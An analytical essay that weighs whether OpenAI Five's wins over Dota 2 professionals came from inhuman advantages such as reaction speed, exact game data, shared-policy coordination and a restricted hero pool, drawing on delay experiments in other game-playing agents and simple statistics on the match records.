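*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) calls a contest unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favor one side. Those circumstances depend on the game, since physical strength should matter in weightlifting but not in chess. The paper also cites a standard from robot soccer, where researchers wanted rules that preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots win, people will agree that they won at soccer and not at a similar game. Under those rules, robots may not run much faster than a person and may communicate only through sounds that people could hear.

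Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven dimensions of fairness. The last column applies them to the Finals.

| Dimension | What the two sides would have to share | OpenAI Five and OG |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form | Exact values for everything in sight, against a screen |
| Output | The same actions, speed, precision and channels of communication | Similar laboratory reaction times, but OpenAI Five had no cursor to aim |
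| Experience | The same amount and kind of practice | 45,000 years of self-play, against a few years per person |
| Knowledge | The same access to what others have worked out | Hand-written item rules, against the tactics of a huge community |
| Compute | The same computing power | No common unit for brains and computers |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, joy and fatigue | Only OG had nerves |
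| Common sense | The same general knowledge of the world | Only OG had any |

Canaan and colleagues think common sense also gives a large advantage to people, who can guess, even in a game they have never seen, that a coin is worth collecting and a fire is worth avoiding. Common sense probably helped OG less than it would help a beginner, because professionals already know what everything in Dota does.

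OpenAI Five's shared policy has no obvious place in the table. Canaan and colleagues ask, under output, whether both sides communicate through the same channels, but the five replicas coordinated mostly by running the same policy. A Motherboard article that they quote came closer to describing this advantage when it compared OpenAI Five to "an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments have disqualified people for using such mice, so part of this complaint is based on rules that human players already had to follow.

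Organizers of contests between people explicitly regulate input and output, for example with weight classes and drug bans. They usually treat the other dimensions as part of a player's skill. People earn praise for practicing more or staying calmer, though the same advantages may look unfair in a machine. This supports treating OpenAI Five's practice differently from its interface.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history of experiences, could compete on completely fair terms. Attempts to make the contest fair become absurd if taken far enough. If people may use every aid the computer has, they could end up relaying moves from the same program, which would then be playing itself. If the rules ban every technique that looks like mere calculation, no program could ever demonstrate mastery of a game.

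This is a good argument against inferring human-level intelligence from a win at Dota. Developers can still test how much one advantage contributed by changing only that advantage and comparing the results.

### Delayed actions in a fighting game

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fast fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second. The agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds, and surpassed human professionals. Their developers called this unrealistic speed the main criticism and trained some slower agents. Agents with a delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds.

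Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, studied reaction delay more systematically. They queued each action so that the game carried it out a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it, and trained separate agents for each queue length. After a day's training against the game's hardest built-in opponent, agents with longer delays, up to 250 milliseconds, had learned more slowly and ended with much lower rewards. The same happened in five of six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds, while results for the sixth, Ms. Pacman, were mixed.

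An agent with a delay does not know what the situation will be when its action takes effect. In Smash Bros., each character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and an attack that suits one of them may be useless a moment later. The agent also has to take into account the actions already waiting in the queue. If it has A possible actions and the queue holds d of them, the number of situations it must tell apart grows by a factor of

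A^d

With ten actions and a queue of six, to take invented numbers, that is a factor of one million.

Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second network that predicts the present state from the last one the agent observed. The network applies the first action in the queue to predict the next state, and repeats this until the queue is empty. The agent then chooses an action for the predicted state. When the researchers trained agents against each other with a queue of four actions, the one that predicted all four steps beat those that predicted two or none by a wide margin.

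They also tested their agents on Professor Pro, the top player in the UK, who ranked 41st in the world. These agents acted on every second frame. By the formula that Firoiu and colleagues give, a queue of d actions then produces an average delay of 2d + 0.5 frames:

| Average delay | Steps predicted | Training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | 0 | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 208 ms | 6 | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
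| 242 ms | 7 | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

Firoiu and colleagues write that the predictive agents came close to even, but the agents won only five of fifteen games. The benefit of prediction is also less certain here than in the games between agents. If prediction had made no difference at 208 milliseconds, the predictive agent would still have taken all three wins about 15% of the time.

Agents that reacted in 33 milliseconds had beaten professionals, but agents with roughly OpenAI Five's delay lost to one. The two projects used different training methods and faced different people, so the delay may not fully explain the difference in results. But the experiments against the computer opponent, in which only the delay changed, also suggest that a longer delay makes agents weaker.

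### Slower and less accurate Capture the Flag agents

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. In each five-minute game, two teams try to steal each other's flags and can shoot opponents to "tag" them. The agents saw the same kind of picture as a human player, at a lower resolution. On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*).

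The agents reacted faster and aimed more accurately than people. They fired 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 milliseconds for people, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. People were better at long range, which accounted for 17% of their successful tags but only 0.5% of the agents', probably because people had a sharper picture and finer control.

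To test how much aim mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues impaired the agents' ability to fire, without retraining them, and had them play scripted bots of medium skill. The agents won less often as their accuracy fell. At about human accuracy, they still won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average lead in flags was no longer clearly larger than people's. Good aim therefore seems to explain much of their margin of victory, though they did not need it to win.

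Jaderberg and colleagues used the same method to make the agents take longer to tag someone. The agents normally needed 233 milliseconds for a successful tag. Raising this to as much as 375 milliseconds did not affect their win rate, but at 448 milliseconds it fell to 85%.

Even the handicapped agents that won 85% of their games reacted faster than humans, who needed 627 milliseconds for a successful tag. The handicap affected only the agents' shooting, so they could still dodge, turn and chase the flag at full speed, unlike an agent whose every action is delayed. However, agents trained with the handicap might have learned to work around it and performed better.

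### A racing agent with slower perception

Sony trained the agent Gran Turismo Sophy to race cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that it normally took only 23 to 30 milliseconds to respond. They trained new versions whose observations arrived 100, 200 or 250 milliseconds late and tested each in solo time trials on one track, Lago Maggiore. All three achieved superhuman lap times.

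Lago Maggiore was a demanding choice because GT Sophy had its smallest lead over people there. In a time trial in July 2021, it beat the professional Valerio Gallo on that track by 0.217 seconds, with a lap of 114.249 seconds. Gallo later drove a lap of 114.181 seconds after studying the agent's line. Wurman and colleagues do not give lap times for the delayed versions, so it is unclear how much the delays reduced that lead.

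The test was easy in another respect, because the agent received the shape of the road for about the next six seconds of driving, and that shape is fixed. An agent that knows the track and its own car can predict where it will be in a quarter of a second. It can't predict an opponent's position as reliably, because the opponent may brake early or swerve.

In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the article, a referee suggests a delay of 250 milliseconds, and the Sony team replies that GT Sophy never raced people with an artificial delay. The team argues that a lower action rate offset GT Sophy's advantage in reaction time, because it acted ten times a second, while a person can turn a wheel smoothly and the game registers the movement 60 times a second. This is not very convincing, because the team had also tried rates of up to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain over ten,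 so the lower rate can't have been much of a handicap.

The race results are better evidence of how much fast reactions help. In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy lost to a team of four top Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70. Sony then enlarged the network, improved its training and gave it better practice opponents, and in October GT Sophy won the rematch 104–52. Like OpenAI Five, the agent had fast reactions before it could beat the best people, and its later improvement came from other changes.

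### AlphaStar's limits

DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II. Canaan and colleagues recount that an early version, which could observe all visible parts of the map at once, beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. For a later public match, its developers made the agent move a camera as a person does, and it lost to MaNa. The camera restriction may have caused the loss, but this was one game with a modified agent against an opponent who had already played an earlier version.

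In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals and colleagues (2019) had AlphaStar play through the game's camera view and limited its action rate, so that its peak rates were substantially lower than those of people. Network latency and computing time delayed its reactions. They argue that StarCraft's designers built the game around human physical limits, and that an agent without such limits would be playing a different game. This argument is close to the robot soccer researchers' idea of preserving the essence of a game.

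Under these conditions, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server, according to Google DeepMind (2019). An agent can evidently play very well with a camera and a limited action rate. The ranking does not show how much stronger AlphaStar would have been without those limits, and reaching the top 0.2% is a lower standard than beating a world champion.

### Human limits in newer projects

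Honor of Kings is a five-a-side game of the same type as Dota 2. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes agents for it that usually respond after 193 milliseconds, 133 for observing and 60 for acting. They average 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top professionals. The researchers raised the delay to 320 milliseconds for an experiment in which people played alongside four agents, because they wanted the agents to perform like high-level humans.

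This delay is about 100 milliseconds longer than OpenAI Five's average. The researchers used it to adjust the agents' strength, not to measure its effect, so there are no before-and-after win rates. Their choice suggests that people who work with such agents expect an extra tenth of a second to matter, even in a game with a lot of strategy.

Elon Musk proposed stricter conditions on 25 November 2025. In a post on X that miscellaneousstuff (2025), in *TLoL*, reproduces, he suggested that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, should try to beat the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is another five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. Musk set two conditions:

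- Grok may only look at the monitor through a camera, "seeing no more than what a person with 20/20 vision would see".
- Its "reaction latency and click rate" may be no faster than a human's.

T1, the reigning world champions from South Korea, replied, "We are ready. Are you?" GameRevolution reports that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, wrote "let's discuss". According to Sheep Esports, most commenters considered T1 the heavy favorites. T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 that he believed his team could win.

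xAI seems to have taken the idea seriously. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed because Elon Musk wanted it to* relays a Business Insider report that the company had a "war room" for teaching Grok the game. But there was still no confirmed date in April 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, and no report of the match seems to have appeared by early October.

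The camera condition would remove most of the advantage that OpenAI Five got from the Bot API. Grok would have to find a hero on the screen, read a health bar and move the view to see another part of the map. Some of the advantage could remain. Canaan and colleagues point out that a program that works from pixels can still judge more accurately than a person whether a target is in range.

Musk's condition on reactions is vaguer. He gave no figure and did not require the delay to vary as a person's does. He limited how often Grok may click but not how accurately. He also did not say whether one model may control all five characters or whether its copies may exchange data. A team of five identical players with constant reaction times and perfect aim could satisfy both conditions.

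### What carries over to Dota 2

A reaction delay would probably hurt an agent less in Dota than it did in Smash Bros. In Smash Bros., two fighters stay close together for most of a game, and nearly every decision depends on what the opponent did a fraction of a second ago. A Dota team also spends many minutes moving, collecting gold and choosing where to attack, when fast reactions matter less. The two games are more alike during team fights, though, and one team fight can decide a match.

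OpenAI Five also had an easier learning problem than the Smash Bros. agents. When it chose an action, only one earlier action had yet to take effect, compared with six or seven in the games against Professor Pro. It also received that pending action as an input. This may help explain why OpenAI noticed no change in its play after raising the delay in 2018. It still could not predict surprises, such as an enemy teleporting out of the fog.

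The most useful number for Dota may be the 559 milliseconds that people took to fire at a new opponent in Capture the Flag. It was measured in actual play and is more than twice the 250 milliseconds to which OpenAI compared its program. It doesn't apply directly to OG, because it includes the time to turn and aim and the players were experienced amateurs. But Jaderberg and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between strong and average human players. If the same is true of Dota, professionals may also react much more slowly in a game than in a laboratory, which would mean that OpenAI Five's average delay was less close to human reaction time than it appeared.

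Their method would also have suited OpenAI Five because it requires no retraining. OpenAI could have made a random share of the finished program's targeted orders fail or hit a neighboring unit, then counted how many games it won against an unmodified copy. The result would have been an upper estimate of the advantage of never misclicking, because the program would not have learned to compensate for the errors.

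Two professional game testers found another way to beat the Capture the Flag agents. Playing on a single complex map, they learned the agents' preferred routes and avoided them, and after six hours of practice they won consistently. When the map changed from game to game, they won only 25% of games. Dota is always played on the same map, which favors opponents who have time to study a program, like the team that won ten games in a row in the Arena.

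None of these experiments measured how much OpenAI Five gained from having one policy control its whole team of five. GT Sophy drove alone in its delay test, and the Smash Bros. and StarCraft agents had no teammates. The Capture the Flag agents did have teammates, but DeepMind trained 30 different agents together and mixed them as teammates and opponents, so they learned to play with partners who were not copies of themselves. They still beat strong human players, which shows that good teamwork between programs does not require identical players, at least in teams of two.

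## Which advantages explain the 2019 wins

OpenAI Five already had its main inhuman advantages in August 2018, when it lost four of five games against strong professional opposition, so they cannot fully explain why it won all twelve of its games against professional teams from October 2018 to April 2019. The biggest change in between was how well the program had learned to play. OpenAI never had it play professionals without these advantages, so it may still have needed some of them to win.

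What made OpenAI Five improve after August and what it needed to beat OG are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other. An advantage that stayed the same throughout would not explain the improvement, but OpenAI Five could still have needed it to win.

### The same advantages, different results

The argument that the advantages do not explain the improvement has four steps:

1. In August 2018, OpenAI Five had a reaction delay of about 200 milliseconds, received the game through the Bot API, used five copies of one policy and could not get tired.
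2. It lost most of its games against professionals that month.
3. It had the same advantages from October on and won every game.
4. Something that stays the same cannot by itself produce a different result.

OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming at The International despite having what Michael Cook, a games researcher quoted in a Reddit thread about the match, called "superhuman information processing". Cook described its reaction time as comparable to a human's, and The Register's report on the match gave the delay as 200 milliseconds.

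Several other things did change. Berner and colleagues list the major modifications to the program, and the dates show how many of the twelve wins came before each one:

| Date | Change | Wins before it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2018 | One courier that enemies can kill; no more "cheating" observations | 0 |
| 26 August 2018 | LSTM twice as large | 0 |
| 27 September – 3 October 2018 | Support for more heroes; timing of Roshan's return | 0 |
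| 12 October – 10 December 2018 | New items; timers for runes and neutral creeps; better data on enemy heroes out of sight | 3 |
| 14 December 2018 | Control of buyback; line-of-sight data | 3 |
| 20 December 2018 | Dota 2 version 7.20 | 3 |
| 23 January 2019 | Better data on area spells and on how long effects last | 7 |
| 5 April 2019 | Dota 2 version 7.21 | 10 |

The first three wins, against Team Lithium on 5 October, are the most informative. Two of these games used the preset line-ups from The International, with the same version of Dota 2 and the same single courier as the two defeats there six weeks earlier. A script still handled buyback, and the program had gained only one notable input, the timing of Roshan's return. Meanwhile, its training had gone from fewer than 92,000 iterations (rounds of 32 updates) to more than 130,000, and a larger LSTM had raised the number of parameters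 from 44 million to 157 million. Apart from the different opponents, little except training and network size can explain the change.

OpenAI did not test how much the larger network contributed. It did run an experiment on another part of training that probably mattered, the time horizon. In training, a reward counts for less the further in the future it is. With a horizon of H seconds, a reward t seconds away has a weight of about

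e^(−t/H)

If an attack pays off after five minutes, the payoff has a weight of 0.7% at a horizon of 60 seconds, 19% at 180 seconds and 70% at 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent, first trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, with longer ones. Horizons of up to 6–12 minutes raised its win rate against its earlier self without faster reactions or better data, though the gains became smaller.

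OpenAI Five's own horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds during the run. Berner and colleagues do not say when, so it is unclear how much this helped between August and October. But the change fits what observers saw at The International. Cook thought the program was bad at big decisions and "surgical" at small ones. If he was right, it was already precise when it lost but lacked judgment about where to be and what to attack.

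OpenAI's one-on-one bot had shown something similar in 2017. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Greg Brockman and his colleague Szymon Sidor describe a week of test games against professionals. The bot won its first two games against a player called Pajkatt but lost the third because of an early item purchase that it had never encountered in training. The engineers added this purchase to the training games and continued training the bot. Sidor recalled that the bot was often too weak to beat the next day's professional until it received the latest parameters. Its interface stayed almost the same that week, so a few days of training could decide whether it beat a professional. However, this is an anecdote about a simpler game, and the engineers were also fixing gaps in the bot's inputs.

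### What twelve wins can show

Twelve wins in a row could be a lucky streak. The usual way to allow for this is to find the lowest win rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the results. For a 95% confidence interval, p is the rate at which twelve straight wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.74

If the games were independent, OpenAI Five's true win rate against such teams was therefore probably at least 74%. The one win in five games in August gives a range of about 1% to 72%, so the two ranges don't quite overlap. If the four losses were distributed at random among all 17 games, all four would fall in the five August games only once in 476 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement.

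The games were not fully independent, because the program played only four different teams after August, and a team that loses once to an opponent is likely to lose to it again the same day. If only the first game against each team counts, the record is four wins in four games and the lower limit falls to 40%, which is too low to show that OpenAI Five was better than the average team it faced. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two calculations, probably closer to the first, because several later games used different line-ups and so were partly new tests.

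### Objections to the comparison

Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) warned that comparing the matches at the beginning and end of August might be unfair because the rules kept changing. This concern applies even more to matches eight months apart.

The most important rule change was the courier. Until 18 August, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI explained that these couriers kept bringing healing items, so the program's heroes could attack constantly instead of returning to base to recover, and that the program's high-pressure style had developed around them. When OpenAI reported the losses at The International, the program had trained with a single courier for only six days, a short time to change its style of play. OpenAI did not blame the change for the defeats.

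Berner and colleagues admit that they also took risks with the training in the last days before The International, trying "high-variance options" in the hope of a surprise improvement. They repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and later concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a bad way to choose it. The program that lost at the event may therefore have been weaker than it could have been, in which case part of the later improvement came from recovering lost performance.

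This cannot be the full explanation, since Team Secret had already beaten the program two games to one on 9 August, with the old couriers and before the final rush. But Team Secret was an unusually hard opponent. In a tweet that The Register reproduced, Brockman described it as fourth in the professional circuit, a higher place than OG held the following April. Even so, weaker opponents alone probably don't explain the program's later results. Brockman wrote in the same tweet, on 21 August, that OpenAI Five had lost to several non-professional teams the week before. It later beat four professional teams without dropping a game, so it had clearly improved, whatever those teams' exact ranks.

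A more serious objection is that an advantage may have little effect until a player is good enough to use it. Suppose an advantage multiplies the odds of winning by four. A program that would win 5% of its games without the advantage would win 17% with it, and still lose most of them. A program that would win 50% without it would win 80%. The same advantage decides far more games for the stronger program.

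If the program's true win rate against professionals was 74%, and its advantages together multiplied its odds of winning by four, it would have won only about 41% of those games without them. The factor of four is invented, but the calculation shows that the August losses reveal little about what the program needed in April. The argument from August to October explains the improvement well, but it doesn't settle whether the program needed its advantages to win.

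The program's advantages also changed somewhat during the winter. Its inputs became more complete, as the table shows, so it had better access to exact data against OG than against Team Lithium. Most of these additions came too late to explain the first wins, but they could have contributed to the later ones.

### Rerun

Berner and colleagues trained Rerun from scratch with OpenAI Five's final network, inputs and rules, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Both programs had the same reaction delay, received the same exact game data, used five copies of one policy and could not tire, so the difference between them came entirely from what they had learned.

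So the interface did not determine how well a program could play. The program that had beaten OG lost almost every game against another program with identical advantages. OpenAI Five had picked up some odd defects during its long development. At one point, a team member found that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one.

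Rerun also complicates OpenAI's explanation for the 2019 wins. OpenAI attributed them to eight times as much training compute, about 800 petaflop/s-days in total (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). By that account, the August program had used about 100. Rerun used only 150 and became stronger than the program trained with 800. More compute was therefore not the only way to improve the program. Starting with a larger network, better inputs and stable rules seems to have made each hour of training more useful.

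The better inputs may thus have made it easier to learn good Dota, a benefit that would not show up when two finished programs play each other. OpenAI did not train an agent that used the old inputs but otherwise matched the final version, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the better inputs from that of the larger network.

Rerun never played a professional team, and a win rate between two programs does not directly predict a win rate against people. Its results show that learning mattered a great deal, but not how either program would have done with human inputs.

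### The small hero pool and the draft

Some Dota players instead attributed OpenAI Five's success to playing an easier game. Both teams had to choose from the same 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In nadipity's thread, Decency calculated that this left 6,188 possible five-hero line-ups, or 0.0037% of the roughly 168 million in the full game. OpenAI Five had practiced with and against all kinds of line-ups from this pool, while professionals had mostly played the full game.

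The small hero pool does not explain the improvement either, because the pool was already limited to 18 heroes in August 2018, compared with 17 in 2019. But the evidence that OpenAI Five needed this restriction is stronger than the evidence for any other advantage. After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training the program with up to 25 heroes. It reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level with them before the Finals. In a match with all 117 heroes, the April 2019 program would have faced about 100 heroes it did not know and would almost certainly have lost.

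It is unclear whether a similar program could have learned the full game with more time. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but they measured this early in training and tested the agents only with a small set of heroes, so it is weak evidence about play at OG's level.

The small pool also made the draft easier for a computer. Two teams can choose from 17 heroes in 4,900,896 ways. For each of these match-ups, OpenAI stored the estimate that OpenAI Five made, in the first moments of the game, of its chance of winning. At each turn, a search program picked the hero that would give OpenAI Five the best chance if the opponents replied as well as possible. With 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion match-ups, too many for this method to work, as Irpan pointed out.

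The choice of heroes could decide a game. OpenAI reported that at the Benchmark in August 2018, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning was 95% after the first draft and 76.2% after the second, and it won both games. The audience chose its heroes for the third game, which it lost after an estimate of 2.9%. Only the method of choosing heroes had changed; the program and its opponents were the same. This makes the event the nearest thing to an experiment on any of OpenAI Five's advantages. Three games are a very small sample, but the difference in the estimates was large.

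The program's estimate of its chance of beating OG rose to 65.1% after the humans' first pick, and Berner and colleagues report that OG's next two picks raised it further. The program may have had a considerable advantage before the first game started, though its estimates came from self-play.

The best reason to doubt that the draft decided the whole series of wins is that half of them did not involve a normal draft:

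| How the teams got their heroes | Against professionals, August 2018 | October 2018 – April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 win, 2 losses | 6 wins |
| Preset line-ups | 2 losses | 3 wins |
| Same heroes on both sides | No games | 2 wins |
| Reversed draft | No games | 1 win |

Berner and colleagues don't explain what a reversed draft was. Presumably the teams swapped line-ups after the draft, which would have given OpenAI Five the heroes it rated lower. It beat Alliance in 28 minutes after a reversed draft. Two games, both against SG Esports, used the same heroes on both sides, so neither team could have had a better line-up. A team with even odds in each game would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games played without a normal draft.

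Six wins in six games give a lower limit of 54% for the win rate, by the same method as before. OpenAI Five was therefore probably better than these opponents even without its drafting program, though perhaps not by much. This group excludes both games against OG because OpenAI Five drafted its heroes in them. Without a game against OG with equal heroes, we can't tell how much drafting helped.

### Reaction speed and stamina

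No one has published an experiment on any of the four advantages built into the program. The available evidence is weaker and consists of comparisons of results before and after a change, testimony from people who played against or built the program, and inference from how it worked.

| Advantage | Best evidence | Part in the improvement | Needed to beat OG? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction speed | Before-and-after comparison, without figures | None | Probably not |
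| Tirelessness | Inference | None | Very unlikely |
| Exact game state | Inference and some testimony | Small at most | Unclear |
| Coordination | Testimony from both sides | Considerable, through training | Plausible |

Of the four advantages, reaction speed has the best kind of evidence, because OpenAI changed it and saw no difference in play, although the company reported no win rates. Results from other games vary too much to rule out an effect, and a slower program might have lost some close fights to OG. But the program went from losing to professionals to beating them while its delay stayed nearly constant, and it's hard to see why another tenth of a second would have reversed that improvement.

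The program also took only a fraction of a second to make decisions that, as The Register noted, often take people a second or two. This faster judgment, as distinct from faster reflexes, may well have helped it against OG.

Fatigue can be set aside because the match was so short. Constant attention is a better candidate, but it did not guarantee sensible play. The Register reported that at the start of the game against paiN Gaming, three of the program's heroes walked around in circles while the human team explored the map. The program was receiving every input at the time but did nothing useful with them.

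### Exact state and coordination

The best argument that exact game data mattered is that OpenAI Five won largely through team fights, which consist of many small decisions made quickly. As an invented example, suppose that winning a fight takes ten correct judgments about range, health and timing. A team that gets each one right 90% of the time gets all ten right in 35% of fights, while a team that gets each one right 97% of the time does so in 74%. A small gain in precision could therefore decide a large share of the fights, and a single fight could decide a game. Real fights allow some mistakes, but greater precision would still win more of them.

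Exact data also helped during training. In the Y Combinator interview, the speakers explain that a network has limited capacity, which they wanted to use for strategy instead of interpreting pixels. Training from images would also have taken more computation, so OpenAI probably needed the Bot API to have a program this strong by April 2019. But the finished program may not have needed every exact health value to win its games against OG.

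However, the program was already precise when it lost at The International, where human players found ways around its precision. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes both human teams trapping the program's heroes in situations they had no strategy for escaping. Exact data on every position did not help the program there because it had not learned what to do.

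Coordination has stronger support because OpenAI credited it over reflexes, and Blitz and JerAx both described it as a main strength after losing to the program. The two players could have misjudged the cause of what they experienced, but they were experts and described the same strength independently.

Coordination also differs from the other advantages because training could improve it. The five heroes shared one policy from the beginning, but that policy had to learn when to gather and when to leave a fight. Team spirit, the setting for how much the heroes shared rewards, had also risen to its maximum of 1 by the time the program received the Divine Rapier, which Berner and colleagues date to 28 November 2018. The change to fully shared rewards therefore took less than five months. OpenAI Five may have coordinated much better against OG than against paiN Gaming, even though it had five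 copies of one policy both times.

Coordination is therefore the most plausible of the four advantages as a major cause of the wins. No one has separately measured how much of it depended on having identical players and how much on strategy that people could copy.

Coordination and exact data are just as hard to separate, because receiving the same exact numbers helped the replicas agree. Suppose all five heroes should attack an enemy if his health is below a certain level, and it is below that level by the typical error (one standard deviation) in a person's estimate. Five people judging this separately would each attack 84% of the time, so all five would attack only 42% of the time. Five replicas sharing one estimate with the same typical error would all attack 84% of the time and all hold back otherwise. With the exact value, they would always attack.

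In this example, sharing the estimate raises the chance of a full attack from 42% to 84%, and making the estimate exact raises it to 100%. An opponent would see only five heroes attacking at once, and could reasonably attribute the attack to perfect teamwork or perfect information.

OpenAI could have separated the effect of exact numbers from the effect of shared information by training three versions of the program. One would receive exact health values, another would receive values with the same random error for all five heroes, and the third would receive values with a different error for each hero. If the version with a shared error played almost as well as the version with exact values, exact numbers would matter little. If the version with separate errors then did much worse than the shared-error version, the program's strength would depend on its heroes receiving the same information.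 Each version would need its own training run, and Rerun, a full run, took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute.
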